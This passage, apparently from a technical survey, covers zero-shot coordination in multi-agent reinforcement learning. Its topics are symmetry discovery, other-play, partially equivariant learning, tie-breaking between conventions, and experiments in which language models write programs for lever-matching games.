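|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard or recent methods | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Agents choosing one after another in a fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random numbers with selective ignoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same network without selective ignoring | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

A fixed order works just as well, but someone has to decide who goes first. Random noise inside the network did not help, so the agents needed a ranking they could all see.

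The method has limits. Agents trained in pairs with three actions never succeeded when a third player joined, although random play would have succeeded 22% of the time. With five players and five actions, training failed altogether. Random play earns a reward in only $5!/5^5$, or about 4%, of those games, so the agents rarely see a success to learn from. In a food-gathering task, selective ignoring made little difference within the training conditions, because the agents were in different places and already saw different things.

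Patil and colleagues tested copies of the same policy. Agents from separate training runs would face a further problem. Agents from one run might learn "the higher number takes action 0", while agents from another learn "the higher number takes action 1". If an agent from one run were paired with an agent from the other, they would always choose the same action as each other. Averaging each policy over the swap of actions 0 and 1 would remove these conventions, but the agents would then choose at random again and succeed half the time.

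## How can an agent tell that a supposed symmetry is broken?

In the ten-lever game that Hu and colleagues used to introduce other-play, two players who cannot communicate each choose a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Strangers who pick at random from the nine better levers match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both pick the tenth, the only lever that both can single out from the rules, they earn 0.9 every time.

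Other-play finds this solution if its symmetries permute the nine equal levers and leave the tenth fixed. In the experiment, other-play agents scored 0.9 with both training partners and strangers, while self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with strangers. Hu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that maximizes the team's own score would never choose the tenth lever.

Now suppose the agent has to discover the symmetries itself. Payoffs are usually noisy, so it needs some tolerance when comparing them. If it treats two levers as equivalent when their payoffs differ by no more than 0.1, all ten levers count as equivalent, and other-play has no reason to favour the tenth. Strangers who each choose among all ten at random earn (9 × 1.0 + 0.9)/100 = 0.099 on average, instead of the 0.9 they would earn by both choosing the tenth.

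A search that judges relabelings by average return is even more likely to miss the difference. Suppose a pool of self-play policies is spread evenly over the nine better levers. Swapping the tenth lever with one of the others affects only a ninth of the pool, so the average return falls by 0.1/9, or about 1%. In Hanabi, *Expected Return Symmetries* used learned relabelings that lowered the score by 3%, which is a larger drop than this.

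### How many pulls does the agent need?

Suppose each payoff includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A standard test compares the average payoffs of two levers. If the agent accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, the number of pulls per lever is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing all ten levers takes about 15,700 rounds in which both players pull the same lever.

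Ten levers form 45 pairs, and in 36 of them the two levers are equal. If the agent tests each pair at the 5% level, it should expect 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false differences among those 36. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the number of pulls needed to about 3,400 per lever.

Finding no difference proves little if the sample is small. After 100 pulls per lever, the uncorrected test would miss the real difference about 89% of the time. The agent also has to keep pulling the tenth lever even though it looks slightly worse, which ordinary self-play would not do.

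Another mistake is to search for a relabeling and test it on the same data, because the best of many candidates will fit those data better than it fits the task. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) addresses a simpler version of this problem, testing for mirror symmetry when the position of the mirror is unknown. The method uses the data to construct a distribution that has the symmetry, then resamples from that distribution to find how much mismatch chance alone would produce. An agent with a simulator can collect fresh data for the test instead.

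### Where symmetries break

| What breaks the symmetry | Example | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | One lever pays 0.9 instead of 1.0 | Relabeled actions have the same effects but different average rewards |
| Dynamics everywhere | A steady wind blows from the west | Relabeled moves end in the wrong place almost everywhere |
| Dynamics in some places | An obstacle blocks one square but not its mirror image | Predictions fail only near the obstacle |
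| Something in an unexplored region | The obstacle is in a part of the map that the agent has never entered | Nothing until it goes there |

As in the corridor example, uneven data can make a symmetry look broken even when the task is symmetric. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, call this unevenness distributional symmetry breaking, as opposed to functional symmetry breaking, where the correct answers violate the symmetry. To measure the unevenness, they randomly relabel half of a data set and train a classifier to distinguish that half from the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the data are symmetric.

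For the corridor data, in which 90% of the steps went left, the best possible classifier scores 70%, because it is correct for 90% of the original steps and 50% of the relabeled ones. Lawrence and colleagues also test how well orientation alone predicts the correct answer, because the classifier's score does not show whether the imbalance matters to the task. For example, orientation helps distinguish a 6 from a 9, so a program that ignores it loses information.

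### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

What happens if a designer builds a symmetry into a network and the task does not fully have it? Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases for each input and relabeling:

- **Correct:** the relabeled input also occurs, and its correct answer is the relabeled answer.
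- **Incorrect:** the relabeled input also occurs, but its correct answer is something else.
- **Extrinsic:** the relabeled input never occurs.

If we turn images of digits upside down, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, since an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

Incorrect symmetry imposes a minimum error rate. Suppose two inputs have different correct answers and make up 30% and 40% of the data. A network that must give both the same answer does best by choosing the correct answer for the more common input, so it is wrong at least 30% of the time. Extrinsic symmetry imposes no such minimum. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) concludes that extrinsic symmetry may even help learning, whereas incorrect symmetry always harms it. Wang and colleagues later showed that extrinsic symmetry can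 be harmful too.

| Test | Type of symmetry | Ordinary network | Symmetric network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed 0 | Correct for half-turns | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Printed 6 | Incorrect for half-turns | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Printed 9 | Incorrect for half-turns | 96.1% | 76.2% |
| Robot sorting two blocks | Extrinsic for reflections | 99.5% | 71.5% |

In the last test, a robot has to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the table have different shades of grey, so a mirror image of the scene never occurs in the data. The symmetric network can distinguish left from right only by the shades.

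For agents trained by self-play, many of the symmetries that matter are extrinsic. In the animal game, for example, swapping the signals turns every episode a trained pair has recorded into one it has never recorded. The pair cannot tell from its own data whether the swap is correct, but those episodes may occur in the first game that one of the agents plays with a partner from another training run.

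### Partially equivariant reinforcement learning

When a symmetry fails only in some places, an agent can keep using it everywhere else. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats this approach most fully. In its simplest test, a single agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid to reach a goal. On an empty grid, rotating the agent, the goal and the moves together by a quarter-turn leaves the task unchanged. Fixed obstacles break this symmetry because they do not rotate with the rest, and the agent observes only its own position and the goal's.

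Chang and colleagues compare the task's true rewards and transition probabilities, $R_N$ and $P_N$, with those of a perfectly symmetric version, $R_E$ and $P_E$, which they compute by averaging the true ones over all the relabelings. Suppose an obstacle blocks a move from one square, but the corresponding moves from the three rotated squares are free. In the averaged task, the move succeeds with probability 0.75 from each of the four squares. The single obstacle therefore makes the averaged probability wrong at all four squares, by 0.75 at the blocked one and by 0.25 at each of the others.

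The mismatch in rewards at a state $s$ and action $a$ is $\epsilon_R(s,a) = |R_N - R_E|$. The mismatch in transitions, $\epsilon_P(s,a)$, is half the sum of the differences in probability over all next states. An agent updates the value of an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next state. If $V_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of any value, using the averaged task shifts one update by at most

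$$\delta(s,a) = \epsilon_R(s,a) + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a).$$

The error then spreads, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states it leads to. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the best action values in the true task and in the averaged one. An update multiplies existing differences by at most $\gamma$ and adds at most the largest $\delta$, so $D \le \gamma D + \delta_{\max}$. Rearranging gives the bound

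$$D \le \frac{\delta_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, a local error can grow up to a hundredfold in the worst case. This bound shows how an error can spread, but it is too loose to predict the error's actual size. For example, in one version of the grid, the agent can cross some obstacles for a penalty of 0.5. If one of four rotated squares carries this penalty, the largest reward mismatch is 0.375, and the bound allows an error of 37.5. But the reward for reaching the goal is only 1 and the penalty for each step is 0.01, so the true value of every square lies between about −1 and 1.

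To stop the spread, Chang and colleagues add a gate $\lambda(s,a)$, which is 0 where the symmetry holds and 1 where it is broken. The error is then at most the largest value of $(1-\lambda)\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero if the gate catches every violation. The agent learns the gate while it learns the task:

1. It trains two networks to predict the next state from the same experience. One is equivariant and the other is unconstrained.
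2. It measures how much their predictions disagree. The equivariant network can learn only the average over all rotations, so the two diverge where the symmetry fails.
3. It flags a state and action if the disagreement exceeds the running average by a chosen number $\kappa$ of standard deviations.
4. It trains the gate to predict these flags.
5. It learns one equivariant and one ordinary set of action values, and uses the ordinary set wherever the gate is 1.

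Continuous control tasks also need a separate policy network. In these tasks, the agent switches to an ordinary policy in any state where the gate is likely to flag at least one action. In the grid, the gate starts learning only after 20,000 of the 100,000 training steps (40,000 with the most obstacles) because early predictions are unreliable. The two networks must also predict the reward to catch violations that affect only rewards.

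The threshold in step 3 is relative, so if a symmetry fails by the same amount everywhere, no state stands out and the agent flags nothing. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to guess whether violations are rare or common. A high threshold worked best for a simulated four-legged robot, while a robot arm did better with a threshold below the average disagreement.

Chang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary learning, strict equivariance and two kinds of approximate equivariance. They ran each test with five random seeds, or eight for the walking and swimming robots.

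| Task | Result for the partially equivariant agent |
|---|---|
| Grid without obstacles | Equal to strict equivariance |
| Grid with obstacles | Best, with a growing lead as obstacles were added |
| Grid with 40 obstacles and 35% of moves going astray | Best, though strict equivariance also did reasonably well |
| One-legged hopping robot | Fastest learner, but ordinary learning ended slightly higher |
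| Four-legged robot | Fastest learner and best final result |
| Swimming robot | Slightly below strict equivariance |
| Robot arm reaching a position | About equal to strict equivariance |
| Robot arm reaching a position and orientation | Best, while strict equivariance became unstable or collapsed |

The method therefore helps most when a symmetry holds in many places but not all. The swimmer's symmetry is almost exact, so the gate has little to correct. A force such as gravity can break a symmetry nearly everywhere, in which case the agent reverts to ordinary learning but still spends compute on the extra networks.

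It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from detecting violations. In the simpler robot-arm task, a fixed, equal mix of the equivariant and ordinary values did about as well as the learned gate. The comparison with approximate equivariance is also imperfect, because in the robot experiments Chang and colleagues adapted one rival method's mechanism instead of reproducing the full method.

### Softer remedies

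Other methods treat a symmetry as a preference that the data can override. In Zhang, Fang and Lan's *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent also learns the symmetries. It learns several transformations, each pairing a change to its internal description of the state with a soft permutation of its actions. A penalty grows with the squared difference between the original and transformed action values. Each transformation's weight depends on the situation, so the penalty can shrink where the symmetry does not apply. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if four transformations each hold in half of the data, the agent learns as though it had 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many samples in the symmetric regions.

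In the ten-lever game, such a penalty would make the tenth lever look more like the others without making it identical. If the penalty on the squared difference between two levers' values has the same weight as the fit to each payoff, a true gap of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.033. Building in an exact symmetry would remove the gap. *Reflex* also reduces its penalty to zero over training. Zhen and colleagues found that this works better than a constant penalty, presumably because the agent benefits from the symmetry early and can learn the exceptions later.

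Describing the task more fully can also restore a broken symmetry. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) embeds an asymmetric system in a larger symmetric one, learns an equivariant policy there, and translates its actions back. For example, wind no longer breaks a rotational symmetry if its direction is part of the state and rotates with everything else. Similarly, if the players can see each lever's payoff, shuffling the levers together with their payoffs changes nothing. A policy can fully respect this symmetry and still choose "the lever whose payoff differs from the rest".

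*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) relaxes equivariance by allowing differences between weights that exact equivariance would force to be equal. These differences can show which symmetries are broken. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) proves that if the weights start out equal, training makes them differ but keeps the network equivariant under every relabeling that leaves both the input and the output unchanged. If the input is ten identical-looking levers and the output is a list of their payoffs, nine of which are equal, these relabelings would be the 9! = 362,880 permutations of those nine levers. But with noisy payoffs, all ten levers would appear to differ, so the agent would still need thousands of pulls to tell which really do.

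For teams, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well a symmetry holds before deciding how far to rely on it. They take an action in some state, take the relabeled action in the relabeled state, and compare the results. If $gs'$ is the next state that the symmetry predicts and $\bar{s}'$ is the one that actually follows, the score is

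$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert gs' - \bar{s}' \rVert^2}{\lVert gs' \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{s}' \rVert^2}.$$

The program relies on the symmetry in proportion to the score $D$, where 1 means perfect symmetry, and reduces this reliance as training goes on. In a task where drones work together to trap poachers, a strictly equivariant team network beat an ordinary one when the symmetry was exact, but did worse once noise partly broke it. The adaptive method beat the ordinary network in both cases. In a test where real robots had to swap places, robots spent 2.1% of the time within 5 centimetres of each other with the adaptive method, compared with 5.6% with ordinary training.

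But the score compares only next states and ignores rewards. In the ten-lever game, every choice ends the game, so the next states always match and $D$ equals 1. The method would therefore rely fully on a symmetry that makes two strangers lose almost all the reward they could earn.

### What carries over to teams?

Most of this evidence concerns how quickly a single agent learns, and the team experiments usually train all the agents together. In *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems*, Bou Chaaya and Bennis (2026) use rotational symmetry to help roadside radio stations choose beams for passing cars, and report gains of more than 50% over standard training. But the stations learn as a team and exchange messages, so they can agree on conventions.

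In such settings, treating a near-symmetry as exact loses little reward. Yu and colleagues prove that if relabeling changes rewards by at most $\epsilon$ and transitions by at most $\delta$, on their measure of distance, it changes the optimal action values by at most $(\epsilon + \gamma\delta)/(1-\gamma)$. The ten-lever game has a single round, so there are no later rewards and the bound is 0.1. This bound is correct for someone who controls both players, since their worst mistake is to choose a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.0. It does not apply to two strangers, who also have to match each other's choice.

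The table shows what happens as the gap between the tenth lever and the others changes, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the same uncorrected test as before. Players who ignore the gap choose at random among all ten levers. The single controller's loss is relative to always choosing a better lever, and the strangers' loss is relative to both choosing the tenth lever.

| Payoff gap | Pulls per lever to detect it | Average loss if one controller of both players ignores it | Average loss if two strangers ignore it |
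|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.001 | 0.89 |

The differences that are hardest to detect matter least to a single controller but are the most valuable to strangers, because a tiny gap is enough to identify a lever and using that lever sacrifices almost nothing. A tolerance for ignoring small differences that is sensible for one agent can therefore be disastrous for a team. Message costs were the same kind of cue in Bullard and colleagues' referential game.

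The detection method of Chang and colleagues would work here if the agent had enough data. When both players pull the same lever, a predictor that treats all ten levers alike predicts the average payoff, 0.99. An unconstrained predictor learns the true payoffs, so the two disagree by 0.09 about the tenth lever and by 0.01 about each of the others. If the agent pulls all ten equally often, the disagreement has a mean of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.024. With $\kappa = 1.5$, a value used in the grid experiments, the threshold is $0.018 + 1.5 \times 0.024 = 0.054$, and only the tenth lever exceeds it. The relative threshold helps here because it adapts to small differences. But after only 100 pulls per lever, noise alone would typically produce disagreements of about 0.1 for every lever.

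The usual response to a violation is not enough for coordination, however. A partially equivariant agent would switch to ordinary learning for the tenth lever, discover that it pays less, and avoid it. An agent preparing to meet strangers should remove from its symmetry group every relabeling that moves the tenth lever, then run other-play with the remaining relabelings, which leads it to choose that lever despite the lower payoff.

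A local violation of a symmetry can also help agents coordinate in places it doesn't directly affect. Suppose two players must meet at the left or right end of a building, and the two sides differ only in a blocked side passage on the left. A single agent can safely treat left and right alike everywhere except near that passage, which is what the gate allows. But two strangers who both know the floor plan could use the blockage to choose a meeting place, by both heading for the right end, even if neither ever goes near the passage. A gate that restores the symmetry everywhere else would prevent them from doing this.

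## Will agents that learn separately treat the same labels as arbitrary?

Two strangers can use a blocked passage to choose a meeting place only if both treat the blockage as a difference that matters. If one heads for the open end while the other treats the two ends as interchangeable and picks one at random, they miss each other half the time. They therefore have to agree, without talking, on what to ignore as well as on what to do. Other-play, which relabels an agent's partner at random during training, assumes that every designer starts from the same list of symmetries and so will agree on what to ignore. Agents that discover symmetries separately are not guaranteed to find the same ones.

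### The label-free coordination problem

Hu and colleagues argued informally that other-play is the best choice for designers who share a learning algorithm but no labels. Treutlein and colleagues made this setting exact so that they could check the argument. In their label-free coordination game, the designers all work on one underlying task:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the task with randomly chosen names for the states, actions, observations and players.
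2. Each designer trains a joint policy on that copy.
3. Each designer keeps the policy for one player and discards the rest.
4. The kept policies, translated back into the original names, play one episode together.

If two designers both use the learning algorithm $\sigma$, their expected return is

$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[J\big(f_1(\pi)^1, f_2(\rho)^2\big)\right],$$

where $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the joint policies they train, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ translate these policies back. When the task has symmetries, several translations are equally correct, so the game picks one at random. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest $U$. An algorithm that always pulls "lever 1" gains nothing here, because the name may refer to a different lever in each copy.

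Other-play does not always solve this problem. In Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so the players can only choose at random. If they pull different levers, nothing determines which of them should change, so they choose at random again. If they pull the same lever, they can now tell it apart from the other one, and they can either both repeat their choice or both switch.

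| Pair | Average in round 1 | Round 2 after a match | Average in round 2 after a clash | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One repeats, the other switches | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Repeating and switching are both optimal under other-play. No relabeling turns one into the other, because a relabeling that swaps the levers in round 1 also swaps them in round 2. If half of all training runs learn to repeat and half learn to switch, randomly paired agents from separate runs score 0 on average, the same as if they chose levers at random in both rounds. They fail to coordinate reliably even though their designers have complete and identical lists of symmetries.

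### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking function that scores every policy. Each designer keeps the highest-scoring policy among those that are optimal under other-play. The function must give a policy and its relabeled versions the same score, and no other optimal policy may tie with them for the highest score. They prove that other-play with a shared function of this kind solves the label-free coordination problem. Strangers then earn the full other-play value, which is 0.5 in the two-lever game, and no designer can do better by being the only one to change algorithms.

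In practice, their method works as follows:

1. Each designer trains several policies with other-play.
2. A program records games played by each policy and replaces the names with neutral ones. The first lever to appear becomes 0, and the next new lever becomes 1.
3. A neural network with random weights, identical for all designers, turns each record into a number. A policy's score is the average of these numbers.
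4. The designer keeps the policy with the highest score.

If two players pull the same lever in the first round and repeat it in the second, the record of their choices is 0, 0 in both rounds, whichever lever they pulled. If they both switch levers in the second round, that round's record is 1, 1. The network gives these two records different numbers, so every designer ends up preferring the same convention.

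Each designer must train enough policies to find the preferred convention at least once. Suppose there are two conventions and each run is equally likely to produce either. A designer with two policies then has the preferred convention with probability ¾, and two such designers agree with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625. With eight policies each, they agree with probability 0.992. Treutlein and colleagues tried up to 32 policies and got close to the best possible cross-play return in both of their test games.

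They still consider the method an unsatisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination. Designers who can agree on the weights of a random network could agree on "repeat" almost as easily, so the method only moves the arbitrary convention from the game into the algorithm. A shared preference for simple behaviour would be a better reason to repeat.

In some games, no tie-breaker can select a sensible policy. Treutlein and colleagues' other test game adds a third lever and a third round, in which player 1 has to pull the new lever. This requirement doesn't affect the first two rounds, but it makes the players distinguishable. After a clash in round 1, the best other-play policies therefore have one particular player change levers while the other stays. Which player changes is arbitrary, and agents that learn separately may choose differently. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players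 toss coins again. But coin-tossing scores lower than fixed roles when the partner follows the same convention, so other-play never learns it and the tie-breaker can't select it.

One proposal is that designers should share only high-level ideas, not random seeds, parameters or code. Its proponents admit that the boundary between ideas and details is vague, and it is especially vague for discovered symmetries. "Ignore differences that don't matter" is clearly an idea, but "count two payoffs as equal if they differ by less than 0.15" could be either an idea or a detail, and designers who choose different thresholds may get different lists of symmetries.

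### When the lists differ

Consider a one-shot game in which two players each choose one of four levers and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. Levers A and B pay 1, C pays 0.9 and D pays 0.7. Each player has learned a list of symmetries from noisy payoffs and then trained with other-play.

- A player who found no symmetries chooses A or B by chance, as in self-play.
- A player who found that A and B are interchangeable chooses C, because picking between A and B would average only 0.5 with a relabeled partner.
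- A player who also treats C as interchangeable with A and B chooses D, because picking among the other three would average about 0.33.

The table shows their average returns when they meet.

| | Partner found no symmetries | Partner treats A and B alike | Partner treats A, B and C alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found no symmetries | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats A and B alike | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Treats A, B and C alike | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

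Only the player who treats just A and B alike has the correct list. That player earns nothing with a partner whose list is different, while two players who make the same mistake earn 0.7.

A discovery method therefore has to be reproducible as well as accurate. Suppose one method always treats A, B and C alike, so its users earn 0.7. A better method finds the correct list with probability $p$ and otherwise makes the same mistake. Two designers who use it average

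$$0.9p^2 + 0.7(1-p)^2,$$

which is more than 0.7 only if $p$ is above ⅞. A method that is right 80% of the time would give them about 0.60, less than the method that is always wrong.

Disagreement reduces the return much less when one action is safe with every partner. In the three-action matrix game, action 3 earns 1 whatever the partner does, so only one of the two players needs to discover that actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable. If each discovers it with probability $p$, the average return is $1 - (1-p)^2$, or 0.96 when $p$ is 0.8.

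Designers can't make their lists compatible just by including as many relabelings as possible. Treutlein and colleagues show why with a version of the two-round game above that has ten levers. After a match, the only sensible choice is to repeat, because players who switched would have nine other levers to choose from. They compare other-play with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, which allows the levers to be renamed in round 2 independently of round 1. Under these extra symmetries, players can't distinguish the lever they just matched on from the others.

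Players using other-play match in round 1 with probability 0.1, for an average of −0.8. In round 2, they earn 1 if they matched in round 1. If they clashed, they choose randomly between the two levers they just pulled, which averages 0. Their average total is −0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.7. Players who respect the larger set of symmetries choose at random in both rounds and average −1.6 in total. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether some definition of symmetry between these two would remove the need for tie-breaking and still let players use everything the game offers.

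### What have experiments tested?

The Hanabi experiment in *Expected Return Symmetries* comes closest to testing agents with different lists of relabelings, because each of the five agents learned its own 11. If each agent drew its own random 64 of the 190 possible action swaps, a partner would have tried only about 3.7 of the 11 swaps on any agent's final list (11 × 64/190). The lists probably overlapped little, yet the agents cooperated well, so agents seem able to cooperate in Hanabi even when their lists differ a good deal.

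But all five agents ran the same program, with the same number of training policies and the same number of relabelings to keep. No published experiment seems to have paired agents that used different discovery methods, or an agent that learned its symmetries with one that was given the true list.

In their Yokai study, published in August 2026, Wolski and colleagues varied the agents' programs instead of their lists. The 22 implementations of other-play differed in network type and depth, starting weights, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule, discount factor and several other settings of the training algorithm. They trained each implementation with eight random seeds, producing 176 policies in all, and discarded the 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 with their own partners.

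| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs of the same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Runs of different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The confidence intervals are consistent with a true gap of about 0.3. To compute them, Wolski and colleagues used each training run in only one pairing per comparison. Otherwise, a few bad runs could distort many scores at once. In one implementation, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest.

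The result does not apply to agents that must discover the symmetries themselves. The agents in the study played a single game with symmetries that people had supplied, so it shows only that details of the network and training hardly matter once the list of symmetries is fixed. A comparable test of discovery would vary the settings that change the list, such as the tolerance for small differences and the number of relabelings to keep. Yokai would be a demanding test, because agents there coordinate much worse if their lists leave out the quarter-turns of the grid.

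### Can a label help if it changes nothing in the game?

Label-free coordination rules out using names, but people often coordinate on names alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Two people picked at random from this group would match about 75% of the time. Schelling called solutions that stand out, as heads did here, focal points. Swapping heads and tails is a perfect symmetry of the game, so agents trained with other-play would match only half the time.

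Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied the opposite extreme in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), where players have no common language for their actions. They must treat all equivalent actions alike until something in the game distinguishes them. In a repeated game, they can choose at random until they happen to match, then use the match as a precedent. Their shared history lets them coordinate without shared names, as it does for players who repeat in the two-lever game.

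*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (2013), by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Christoph Kuzmics, covers the cases in between. It treats a game's description, or frame, as information about which symmetries the players can still see. Take three levers with equal payoffs, one red and two blue. Based on payoffs alone, all six reorderings are symmetries, but once colour counts as a difference, only the identity and the swap of the two blue levers remain. The red lever is the only one that stays in place under either, so two players can both choose it.

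This works only if both players see the colours and both expect colour to matter. If one player chooses red and the other ignores colour, they match one time in three, as they would without colours. Whether a label is arbitrary therefore depends on the partner as well as the game. A label that has no effect on the rules can still help two agents if both see it and are in the habit of using it, but an agent cannot learn its partner's habits by testing the rules for symmetry.

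### Levers with private numbers

Language models learn from human text, so they might share human habits. Hayler and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with a set of small cooperative games. Some of their agents chose each action during play, after reading a description of the situation. Others wrote a program in advance that specified how both players should act. The agents' instructions were to coordinate with partners that might be different models.

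In the game Permuted Levers, two players each choose one of five levers in each of ten rounds and earn 1 whenever they match. The levers are numbered, but each player sees them in a different random order that stays fixed throughout the game, so one player's lever 1 may be the other's lever 4. The players know that the orders differ but not what they are. After each round, each player sees the partner's choice under the player's own numbering and can therefore copy it in the next round.

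No strategy can make the players match in round 1 more than a fifth of the time. The best they can hope for is that after a clash, one player stays and the other moves to the first player's lever. They would then average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2. Strangers have no way to assign these roles, but each can toss a coin after every clash to decide whether to stay or move. They then have an even chance of matching in each new round, and average about

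$$10 - 0.8\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) \approx 8.4.$$

The table shows how the agents that wrote programs actually did.

| Model | Both players from one program | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.11 | 3.00 | 4.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.44 | 7.87 | 6.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.54 | 6.44 | 5.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 | 9.18 | 6.20 |
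| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 5.15 |

Agents that chose actions during play did somewhat better. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08, still below the score for tossing coins.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored very low, at 2.27, because it treated private numbers as public. In the reasoning that Hayler and colleagues reproduce, it started with lever 1 because the lowest number was a focal point. After a clash, it would move to its partner's lever if that lever had a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay. It assumed that one player would see a higher number and the other a lower one.

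But each player is on its own lever 1, so each sees the partner on a higher number. Both move, so they trade places. Each now sees the partner on lever 1, the lowest number, so both stay there for the rest of the game. They earn 10 if they match by luck in round 1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2, close to the measured score.

The same rule works well with a different partner. DeepSeek V3.2 described a program that also starts on lever 1 but copies its partner after every clash. If this program and Claude's clash in round 1, they swap levers in round 2. Claude's program then stays, DeepSeek's copies it, and they match from round 3 onwards, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4. Two programs that both kept copying would swap levers forever.

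Claude's score of 9.18 with separately written programs is close to the maximum of 9.2. The paired programs had presumably settled on opposite roles, with one moving and the other staying. This may well have been luck, since the six runs formed only three pairs. Unusually, a typical program did better with other models' programs (5.49 on average) than with itself (4.58). A higher score with strangers than with a copy therefore does not necessarily show that the agents understood which labels to ignore.

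### Shared words without shared habits

When both players see the same labels, shared habits can help. In a game that Hayler and colleagues call Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player has card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice and responds. Playing B is safe and lets the pair earn 8. The pair can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal the card, but either letter could stand for either card. Most of the programs matched alphabetical order to numerical order, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. This habit helped programs by different models average 9.53 together, more than the 8 from the safe choice that other-play or off-belief learning would recommend.

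The payoffs in the original version of the game make it best to use A for card 2 and C for card 1, so an agent that ignored the names would have only one best policy to find. But some programs still matched the letters and numbers in order, and the average score for different models fell to 6.48, below the safe score of 8.

The same conflict appeared in a simple lever game. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing to it. The agents could have coordinated using either cue, as long as they all used the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

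Habits also vary with wording that doesn't affect the rules. In the game where Alice can signal an animal to Bob with a light, some programs sorted the words alphabetically, which paired "cat" with "off" and "dog" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, or assumed that "on" comes first. In German, the alphabetical order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). When Hayler and colleagues translated the game into German or replaced the on/off signal with a red or blue light, several models changed how often they chose the safe option.

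Even copies of one model didn't reliably share a habit. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was identical to itself, it showed Bob the animal in about 5% of trials, compared with about 75% before. It turned the light on instead, regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal contained no information about the animal. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal in at most 11% of trials, while Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74% as it was allowed to reason for longer.

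The written principles that solved the animal game are in effect an agreement to avoid any signal or role that an agent could swap for an equivalent one. They also led the agents to choose the lever with the 1.01 payoff. In Permuted Levers, the average score across different models rose only from 5.49 to 5.92, but Gemini's programs went from 6.54 to 8.36 when paired with themselves, which is the score expected from coin-tossing.

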